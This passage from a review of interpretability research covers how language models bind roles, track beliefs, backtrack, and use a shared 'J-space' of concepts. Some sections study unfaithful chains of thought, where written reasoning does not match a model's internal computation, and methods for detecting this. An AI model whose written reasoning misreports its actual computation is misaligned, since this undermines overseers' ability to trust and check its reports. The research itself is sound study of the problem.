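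| What varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 words | 5% | 500 words | Close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

Networks could answer new prompts well without having a high flip rate. The networks with a 100-word vocabulary reached high accuracy while barely using roles, which they developed only after much longer training. When every word had a fixed role in training, networks with this small vocabulary also failed on prompts that reversed the roles, a weakness that a test on familiar kinds of prompt would not have revealed.

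A plain MLP, which has no attention heads, also reached a flip rate of 100%. A high flip rate therefore shows that a network represents and uses roles, but not that it does so with the heads Yang and colleagues described. Li and Webb say that how the MLP does this remains an open question.

### Tracking who believes what

Rules with several variables also require binding, which means keeping track of which value belongs to which variable. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies binding in short stories about what characters know. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque, and the prompt states that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw. Carla therefore believes that the cup contains coffee. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should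 answer "unknown".

The model doesn't seem to connect the words "Carla", "cup" and "coffee" directly. It labels each by its order of appearance, so Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs. Their account of how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers a question about Carla and the cup has four steps:

1. The positions of "Carla" and "cup" hold the labels "second character" and "second object" (layers 20–34).
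2. The position of "coffee" receives copies of both labels and also holds its own, "second drink" (layers 33–38).
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the end of the prompt receives copies of their labels too. Attention matches these with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
4. The model uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and copies it (layers 52–56).

Steps 3 and 4 are lookbacks. In a lookback, the model stores one copy of a reference beside some information and another copy where it may need that information later. When the copies match, an attention head brings the information forward.

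To check the last step, the researchers used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They patched the activation from the end of that prompt into the original story, where the answer was "coffee". Patching at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer". "Beer" is not the correct answer to either prompt, but it is the first drink in the original story, so the patched activation must have carried the label "first drink" rather than a specific word. After layer 56, the same patch gave "tea" because the model had already retrieved the word.

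A different lookback seems to handle statements about who can see whom. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, he should also know about the coffee. The model appears to create a reference for this statement and use it later to retrieve information about Carla. Patching located the retrieval between layers 24 and 31. Because the stories have only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves.

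The word "belief" may suggest more than these experiments tested. In the story about Bob and Carla, each container is filled once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it, and nobody has a false belief. The results explain in detail how the model looks up which character did what, but explain less completely how it works out what that character knows. Models also varied in their ability to do the task. With statements about who could see whom, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 92% correctly, compared with 31% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

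### New content, longer problems and natural text

The studies varied the content of their prompts much more than the length or form:

| Study | Templates or forms | Content | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | One format | Unseen trees with numbered nodes | Full climbs of up to five steps, with partial paths and guesses beyond |
| *A Implies B* | One template | Different letters and truth values | Two rules, only one of them relevant |
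| Kim and colleagues | 15 valid forms, with full success on four | Letters, numbers and words, with weaker results for false premises | Two premises |
| Yang and colleagues | Two patterns in one format | Random words | Two examples and one question |
| Prakash and colleagues | Four story templates | 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents | Two characters and two objects |

The best evidence that models use operations that work on any content comes from matching and retrieval. Large language models can mark a word's role or order of appearance, compare that mark with another and retrieve the associated word. Intervening on these marks produced answers that neither of the original prompts called for, which is hard to explain if the model only associates particular words. Such operations are useful for almost any reasoning about a prompt.

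The evidence for deduction itself is weaker. The tree network follows a chain of relations, but it was trained to do only that. In the general models, researchers found heads that select a rule or suppress a repeated term, but did not show that these heads would produce the right conclusion for an argument with a different logical form.

Transfer to natural text has been tested least. Prakash and colleagues report that their mechanism also appears in BigToM, an existing collection of stories about beliefs, and in two other models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They still needed their own templates for most experiments, because changing one detail of a BigToM story can make the rest incoherent. For example, if a gate stays closed, the flood that follows no longer makes sense. Longer problems are easier to construct, and *A Implies B* lists testing longer chains of rules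 as future work.

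## Long written reasoning

The deduction circuits work within a fixed number of layers, without writing out intermediate steps. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought, which may run to thousands of tokens, before answering.

Each of those tokens takes a separate pass through all the model's layers, so writing a result down avoids the depth limit on silent reasoning. Once "Texas" is written, the next pass receives it at the first layer and can use every layer to find the capital. The text therefore carries the state of the reasoning from one pass to the next, although later passes can also attend to the activations at earlier tokens.

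Most circuit methods explain how a model produces one token, so explaining a reasoning chain of 4,000 tokens would require thousands of separate explanations and an account of how they connect. Models also usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute, so the same problem can lead to different chains and different answers. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of a step over many runs.

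Some studies of long reasoning find an internal signal that triggers a behaviour, such as the model rechecking its work. Others find a step in the written text that the answer depends on. Both are easier to find than the operations the model uses to work out what to write.

### Finding the sentences that matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analyzed chains of thought sentence by sentence. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, on ten mathematics problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

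An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to stop the model after it and demand a final answer. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations came out as the most important sentences. But an early plan can make a calculation almost inevitable, and this test gives the plan no credit because the model has to answer before it has done the calculation. They therefore let the model finish its reasoning:

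1. Keep the chain up to and including the sentence, let the model complete it 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the chain just before the sentence and let the model complete it 100 times, so that it writes something else or repeats itself.
3. Discard the runs from step 2 in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

importance of S = KL[ p(answer | a different sentence in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

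KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the model answers "20" in 80% of runs and "19" in 20% without the sentence, and the reverse with it. The sentence's importance is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83. If the sentence made no difference, its importance would be 0. Without step 3, a crucial sentence would look unimportant if the model nearly always wrote an equivalent one in its place.

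On this measure, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt, including those that backtrack, had more influence than calculations and recalled facts. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The model's chance of answering correctly falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where it decides to convert the number to decimal. The older test doesn't detect this rise, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion at that point.

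Bogdan and colleagues also looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. The same heads tended to do this on different problems, and they attended most to sentences involving planning, doubt or checking. Ablating them lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did. However, across sentences, the correlation between attention from these heads and influence on later sentences, as measured by resampling, averaged only 0.22. The researchers also warn that a sentence's position in the chain confounds the analysis of these heads.

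To trace connections between sentences, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the binary problem, this linked the decision to recheck "20 bits" with the later discovery that the two answers conflict, and with the explanation that leading zeros don't count. Blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar state, but the results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains. The average correlation was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

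Bogdan and colleagues describe the pattern in the binary problem as a tentative circuit, although its parts are sentences rather than model components. They identified steps in the reasoning and, with less certainty, some of the attention heads that attend to those steps. Their account doesn't explain how the model arrived at the plan to convert to decimal or how it carried out the conversion.

### What triggers backtracking

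Backtracking is one of the clearest differences between reasoning models and ordinary ones. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, and the ordinary models wrote 14.4. The reasoning models used a larger share of their sentences to backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples, and a smaller share to add knowledge.

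A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it writes, to make a behaviour more or less common. According to Bogdan and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues found such directions for planning and backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues left deduction out of their steering experiments because they consider it fundamental to any language model, not specific to reasoning models. Their directions therefore trigger behaviours that organise the reasoning, but don't explain the deduction that happens in between.

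*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derives steering vectors for backtracking from tokens shortly before the model backtracks, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. These vectors steered the model better than vectors from the moment of backtracking, so the relevant signal is probably present before the model writes a word such as "Wait".

The study also derived vectors from the base model, the version before reasoning training, as it read the same chains of thought. It concludes that the base model already represents something that backtracking depends on, and that training puts it to a new use. If this is right, it would help explain where the behaviour comes from, but a direction that makes a model backtrack doesn't reveal what mistake, if any, the model has detected.

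### Features that respond to reasoning words

Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for reasoning. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it learns to reconstruct its input activations. A common procedure compares each feature's activity on chains of thought and on other text, then labels the features with the largest difference "reasoning features". But chains of thought also contain more words such as "wait" and "therefore", so the procedure can select features that respond only to those words.

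Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why a sparse autoencoder might detect verbal cues but miss the reasoning. They split an activation into a verbal cue, which lies along one fixed direction, and the rest of the reasoning, which varies between examples and spreads over many directions. In their simplified model, the penalty on feature activity shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero.

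Suppose the cue has size 1 and the rest has the same total size, spread evenly over 100 directions. The part in each direction has size 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the penalty removes 0.2 from each coordinate, the cue shrinks to 0.8 and everything else becomes zero.

To test real features, Ma and colleagues took 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset and selected, for each one, the 100 features that best separated chains of thought from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active. Some of these effects were small, and in the 14 combinations reported in most detail, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

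They examined 248 of the features that had not responded. For each one, another language model guessed what pattern the feature detects. It then wrote text that fit the guess but contained no reasoning, and rephrased real reasoning to keep the meaning but avoid the pattern. None of the features passed the test for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

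This is strong evidence against taking the label at face value, but the test was very demanding. The other model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature that detects real reasoning imperfectly could also fail. Each text was only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room to test for a feature that follows an argument across several sentences. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison, and say that reasoning may be spread over many features.

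*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) suggests that part of the problem comes from training on individual tokens. It trains autoencoders on chunks of text and tests them on passages where the reasoning backtracks without the usual verbal cues. The best chunk-level feature detected 66% of these passages, while the two token-level methods detected less than 5%. However, a feature that detects backtracking in text may play no role in causing the model to backtrack.

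### Patching from a chain of thought into a direct answer

Activation patching usually swaps activations between matching positions in two prompts. A chain of thought is much longer than a direct answer, so their positions don't match. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) instead go through the chain one token at a time. They take an attention head's output at each token and insert it into the direct-answer run just after "The answer is". They then measure how much closer this brings the direct-answer run to the chain-of-thought run, both in the right answer's lead over its closest rival and in the full output distribution.

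The researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small ordinary model, and simple word problems. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, so they grouped the source tokens by part of speech, selected the most effective heads for each group, and patched all of these together. This moved the direct-answer run towards the chain-of-thought run, whereas patching in random activations did not.

Activations from a different problem's chain also helped, though less. These can't contain the answer to the current problem, so part of the effect must come from something more general, perhaps a signal about the form of the answer. Ablating the selected heads reduced accuracy, but it also disrupted the model's ability to produce numbers and to separate the worked example from the new question, so Dura and colleagues describe the heads as supporting reasoning. Their source activations come from the whole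 chain, but the method explains only one output token.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patch the whole residual stream at one token and layer from a chain-of-thought run into a direct-answer run, then let the model continue writing. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama 3.1 8B solves 8.7% when it answers directly and 84.6% with a chain of thought. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, sometimes even when the chain had ended in a wrong one.

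That figure overstates how reliably patching works, because it counts a problem as solved if any patch succeeds. Trying every token of a 150-token chain at half of the model's 32 layers gives 2,400 attempts. In Llama, individual patches succeeded between 18% and 33% of the time, depending on the layer, which is still well above the model's 8.7% for direct answers. Random vectors of the same size reproduced only 20.7% of the successful patches, so the activations carry something useful.

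The patches may not carry the results of the reasoning, though. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, and patches from numbers used in calculations only 13.2%. Patches from the first quarter of the chain also worked better than those from the last. If patches carried the results, one would expect the opposite. Mehrafarin and colleagues also found that patches from verbs and names more often made the model write out its reasoning. A plausible alternative is that many successful patches switch the model from answering directly to reasoning step by step.

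### When a written step affects the answer

These patches show what activations from a chain of thought can do in another run, but not whether the model relied on its written reasoning in the original run. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, test this by taking a chain that led to a correct answer, altering one step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. The altered step might contain a wrong number or a confident claim that a wrong option is right. The model can ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

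For Gemma-2-9B, errors spread more often on tests that the model found harder:

| Test | Accuracy without interference | Altered steps that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The three tests didn't all use the same alterations, so comparisons within MMLU are better evidence. The question format and alterations were the same across MMLU subjects, and the share of errors that spread ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that written steps constrain the answer more when the task is harder for the model. They found the same trend in Llama-3.1-8B and a weaker one in a reasoning model, where fewer errors spread overall.

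The paper's analysis attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of alteration. The 0.8% probably understates the effect of the type. On the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, misleading statements led to a wrong answer in at most about 24% of cases, while wrong numbers did so in 64.5%.

"Decorative" is also too strong a word for the chains on easy problems. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B fails most GSM8K problems without a chain of thought, so the written text matters as a whole. A model can recover from one bad step because it still has the question in its context and can recompute the correct value as it continues. A model that follows a false claim on a hard question may do so only because the claim is stated confidently and the model is uncertain of the answer. The experiment identifies steps that can change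 the answer, but Jia and Mu stress that it doesn't test whether the text reflects the model's internal computation.

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) define a strategy for each task, such as answering a two-step question by first working out the intermediate fact. They then check whether the strategy appears in the model's written reasoning and whether a probe detects it in the activations. Their score for agreement between the two checks, on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 across three models and three tasks.

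In 32% to 54% of cases on two-step questions, the models wrote down an intermediate name that the probes couldn't find. The models may have reached the answer by a shortcut, like the direct edge from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the probes were right on only 83% to 91% of held-out examples, so some of these cases may be probe errors.

Hong and colleagues then trained the models with agreement as a reward, which raised the score by about a quarter of its original value on average. On two-digit multiplication, training made the models' internal computation follow the written steps more closely. On the other two tasks, it mostly changed what the models reported, so a better match between text and activations can come from a change in either one.

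Attribution graphs are another way to check written reasoning against the inside of the model. Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the computational graph behind a chain of thought to verify its steps. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* that researchers have so far used such step-by-step graphs to train classifiers of correct reasoning only on short chains. To handle longer chains, Shen and colleagues choose a few tokens in each sentence where the model is uncertain and a different token would change what follows. They trace a small graph around these tokens and compress it into a vector.

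Shen and colleagues compare the sequence of vectors, which represents the internal reasoning, with a second sequence that represents the written sentences. They treat a large mismatch as a sign that the text is unfaithful, and report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets. But the representation of the written text also comes from the model's own activations, so it isn't independent evidence. The compression also removes the readable features that made attribution graphs useful as explanations, so the method can flag a suspicious chain of thought but can't show what the model did instead.

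### Strengthening the components behind a correct step

If researchers have found the components that do the reasoning, strengthening those components should improve it. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*. They start with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same word problem and look for the token that decides the outcome. To find it, they give the model longer and longer beginnings of one solution, letting it complete each in the most probable way, until adding a token changes whether the final answer is right.

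In one problem, the incorrect solution diverges after "6 girls were absent, but". If the next word is "the", the model goes on to the right answer; if it is "no", the model goes wrong. The researchers then search for attention heads and MLP neurons that favour the better word when their output is doubled, and train only those. This table gives accuracy on new problems:

| Model | Original | Selected components trained | All components trained | Share selected |
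|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 0.17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 1.59% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 0.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 0.25% |

Changing so few components was enough to improve all four models. However, training every component on the same decisive tokens worked about as well, so most of the gain doesn't depend on selecting the right components. Finding the right token mattered more consistently, as every model improved less when Prakash and colleagues used the first difference between the two solutions instead of the decisive one. Both versions left the models' scores on tests of other abilities mostly unchanged.

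The new problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, with different details, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of mathematics. The method locates a decisive step and a set of components that can promote the right word at that step. Those components may help produce the word without doing the reasoning that makes it right.

### A web agent that invents page elements

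An agent is a language model that acts in an environment, where each action changes what it reads next. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability methods on one such agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. It often tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, apparently because searching fitted its plan.

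The researchers first looked for the components responsible for the invented actions. They amplified each MLP layer and added noise to each attention head while the model was choosing valid actions. Any errors this caused were mostly strings of nonsense rather than plausible inventions. Adjusting several components together corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions. One combination corrected 5.9% but spoiled 27.6% of the valid ones.

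Finding the relevant part of the prompt was also difficult. Corrupting the list of actions cut the probability of "Search" to about 0.33, compared with about 0.68 when other parts were corrupted, so the list contributed to the error. But the experiments did not show which property of the list mattered. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element and could copy it from its history when the list was corrupted.

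They also could not construct good contrast pairs. When they removed the action the agent had chosen, the agent invented an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs then diverged onto different pages.

Reading and steering the activations worked much better. Before the model had written anything, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether it would invent an action. Given one invented and one valid action, the probe ranked them correctly 80% of the time. Steering along a similar probe's direction, at the point where the model starts to name the page element, corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At the overall error rate, that would reduce invented actions from about 33% to about 10%. However, a corrected action exists on the page but may still be the wrong one.

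This success depended on how the prompt presented the list of available actions. When Aghzal and colleagues changed it from JSON to a numbered list, both the probe and the steering became much less effective, although the actions were the same. The signal they had found precedes the error and can often be used to prevent it, but it partly reflects formatting and doesn't explain why the model expected a search box.

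## Internal concepts that many tasks share

The probes and steering directions found in long reasoning each concern one behaviour, such as backtracking or inventing a page element. A representation that many tasks use would be better evidence of general reasoning. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report a small set of such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This is the most direct claim among the six cases to have found something that general reasoning depends on.

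The title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes run in the brain in parallel, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that all of them can access. Gurnee and colleagues claim that a concept such as France has one internal representation that the model can use for whatever task the prompt requires. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

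### The Jacobian lens

The researchers looked for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a small change in the residual stream at one layer on the residual stream at the last layer. For small changes, this effect is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes it:

change in final stream at t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) × change in h_l,t

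Here h_l,t is the residual stream at layer l and token position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one.

The Jacobian for a single prompt depends partly on what that prompt asks. In a question about a spider's legs, strengthening the representation of "spider" promotes "8", which it wouldn't do in a story about a spider. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over positions in 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each:

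J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Suppose that strengthening a representation by one unit raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 in each of 100 prompts, and the logit of "8" by 3 in only one. The average increase is 0.5 for "spider" and 0.03 for "8", so the lens labels the representation "spider".

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step:

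lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_l × h_l))

W_U is the matrix that converts the final stream into logits, and norm is the normalisation applied before it. The result ranks tokens by how much the activation would, on average, increase the model's chance of writing them, now or later.

The logit lens uses the same formula without J_l. It assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one, which is roughly true only late in the network. On a question whose answer was the colour of Mars, both lenses showed "Mars" and then "red" in later layers. Below layer 58 (with layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100), the logit lens gave meaningless fragments, while the Jacobian lens already showed "color". On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's.

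The Jacobian lens predicts the model's next token less well than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see intermediate steps. The tuned lens, which researchers train to predict the output, showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and did not show the step before it.

At each layer, the lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction, called its J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so any activation could be reproduced by some combination of them. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it.

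Most of their experiments swap two concepts. If an activation has a value of 4 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", the swap changes these values to 1 and 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Reporting a concept and holding it

Gurnee and colleagues tested five properties. The first is that the model can report what is in the J-space. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens just before the answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". This result is unsurprising because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says.

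A stronger test used concept representations derived without the lens, by averaging activations on prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. Only 6–7% of the variance in these representations lay in the J-space. The researchers scaled the parts inside and outside the J-space to the same size and swapped each separately. Swapping the part inside put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

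The second property is deliberate control. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the output.

The researchers also checked whether instructions affect the J-space more than other representations. In one case, they told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. Across four kinds of text, such instructions typically raised the lens's reading of the imagined property by several standard deviations, but the reading of a probe with its J-space part removed moved by no more than about one. Text that really had the property moved this probe's reading by three to six standard deviations.

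The model has limited control over what appears in the J-space, though. Mentioning a concept or a sum put it there nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about it made little difference, but describing it as irrelevant reduced its presence.

### One concept, several questions

The third property is that the model uses these concepts in silent reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal representation changes the answer to "6". On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

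Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, so the model uses the concept before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap bypassed the second step because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8".

The researchers again compared the J-space with the rest of the representation, using probes for the unstated concept. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part of the probe changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest, which carried most of the variance. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space values fixed, so most of the effect of swapping the rest also passed through the J-space.

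The fourth property is that many tasks use the same concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test with four prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency. Making the same replacement of the concept "France" with "China" in each case led the model to answer "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". This test used one place in several operations, whereas the Dallas study swapped different places into a single operation, finding a capital.

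Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model doesn't keep separate copies of the country for different questions, because editing one copy should change at most one answer. That conclusion is a little too strong, because swapping the country at every token position and across a band of layers could have changed several copies at once. The experiment does show that all four operations can use the same representation of a country, which matters more for general reasoning.

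It worked much less well for other kinds of concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested four categories with four questions each:

| Category | Swaps that gave the intended answer |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96, with months doing better |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 (40%) |

Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them within it in a form that the vectors for number words don't capture. The France example is therefore one of the best cases, and the evidence for a representation shared across tasks is strongest for countries.

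### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The fifth property is that automatic processing doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish, set it several tasks, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
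| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first three kinds of question in nearly every trial and had almost no effect on the other two tasks. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all five tasks. A word's appearance in the lens therefore doesn't show that the model is using the concept for its current task, which is also a limitation of probes.

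In other cases, the information entered the J-space only when a question required it. To break lines at the right width, the model has to keep track of their length. When it was just continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", or "65" after the swap. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", or "S" after the swap. The model could therefore use the count for a routine task without the J-space, but it used the J-space to do something new with the count.

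### Ablating the J-space

If flexible reasoning depends on the J-space, removing the J-space's contents should damage that reasoning and little else. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token and removed the activation's component along each. They ran light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation, each over a different range of layers. To avoid simply blocking the model's next word, they spared the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run.

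Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to near zero. It had much less effect on next-token predictions in ordinary text. The researchers then tried fourteen tasks, using the unablated Haiku 4.5 as a reference:

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
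| Fell well below Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |
| Much smaller with a written chain of thought than without | Word problems (GSM8K) |

The two sets of word-problem results are especially informative because they come from the same problems. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the J-space. This fits the earlier finding that written steps let a model avoid the limits on silent reasoning.

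The division between the other tasks is harder to interpret. Most tasks that survived the ablation let the model choose from a few options or copy from a passage, while most that failed required it to produce new words. Ablating directions tied to words could directly harm word production, and exempting the most likely next tokens protects only the next word, not one planned for later. But the word problems are evidence that this isn't the complete explanation, since a written solution also requires many new words.

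Trivia is also hard to classify, because the paper lists one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks, but the trivia score fell sharply. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, so "automatic" is partly a label for the tasks whose scores didn't fall much.

They ablated random directions over the medium range of layers as a control for the tests on two-step questions and ordinary text. They used stricter controls when testing how models describe experience. Ablating the J-space made these descriptions much flatter and more mechanical, while disturbances of the same size in other directions left them nearly unchanged. General damage to the activations therefore can't explain this result, but the result concerns style more than reasoning.

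### The size and position of the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position. These account for no more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. The lens shows meaningful content from about layer 38 to layer 92, with layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100. It shows mostly noise in earlier layers and mostly the next token in later ones.

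Fewer than 25 separate ideas fit at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at once across these layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all of them appeared early on, including those it had not yet read. The researchers interpret this as a representation of the category spread over many words.

The researchers also identified attention heads that copy J-space content from one token to another especially strongly and faithfully. When they ablated the top 1% of heads on this measure, the rate at which the model could report an inserted concept fell from 54% to 9%. Ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate. These heads are the closest thing in the study to a circuit, but they only explain how concepts move between tokens, not how the model reasons with them.

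### From intermediate results to operations

The lens can partly explain how a model does arithmetic. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model must compute 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 in the final layers. Patching in other values changed the answer at matching depths, so the model uses each result at these depths.

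To see how the results connect, the researchers built an attribution graph for this sum in Sonnet 4.5, with J-lens vectors as its features. The representation of 42 received input from 21 and from the word "doubled". Swaps confirmed several of the links:

| Swap | Implied calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | The answer became 70 |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 became much more likely |
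| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 became much more likely |
| 4 or 17 for another number | A different first sum | Almost no effect |

The first three rows are strong evidence that later steps operate on whatever value the J-space holds. Putting in 63 has different effects depending on which result it replaces, as it would in a real calculation. The last row suggests that the model adds 4 and 17 outside the J-space and that only the result enters it.

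Even for the multiplication, the graph shows the inputs and the output but not how the model gets from 21 to 42. Most of the influence on the answer passed through the part of the activations that the J-lens vectors didn't describe. The heuristics and helix accounts of addition were attempts to explain this kind of step, and the J-space doesn't replace them. Gurnee and colleagues also say they haven't identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

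The lens can help explain individual components. When the researchers applied it to one transcoder feature, the input side favoured words for water in many languages together with common French words, and the output side favoured "eau". This suggests that the feature prompts the model to start writing "eau" when the concept is water and the language is French. The evidence for this rule comes from the feature's weights, so interventions would still have to confirm it. The same approach might reveal other operations.

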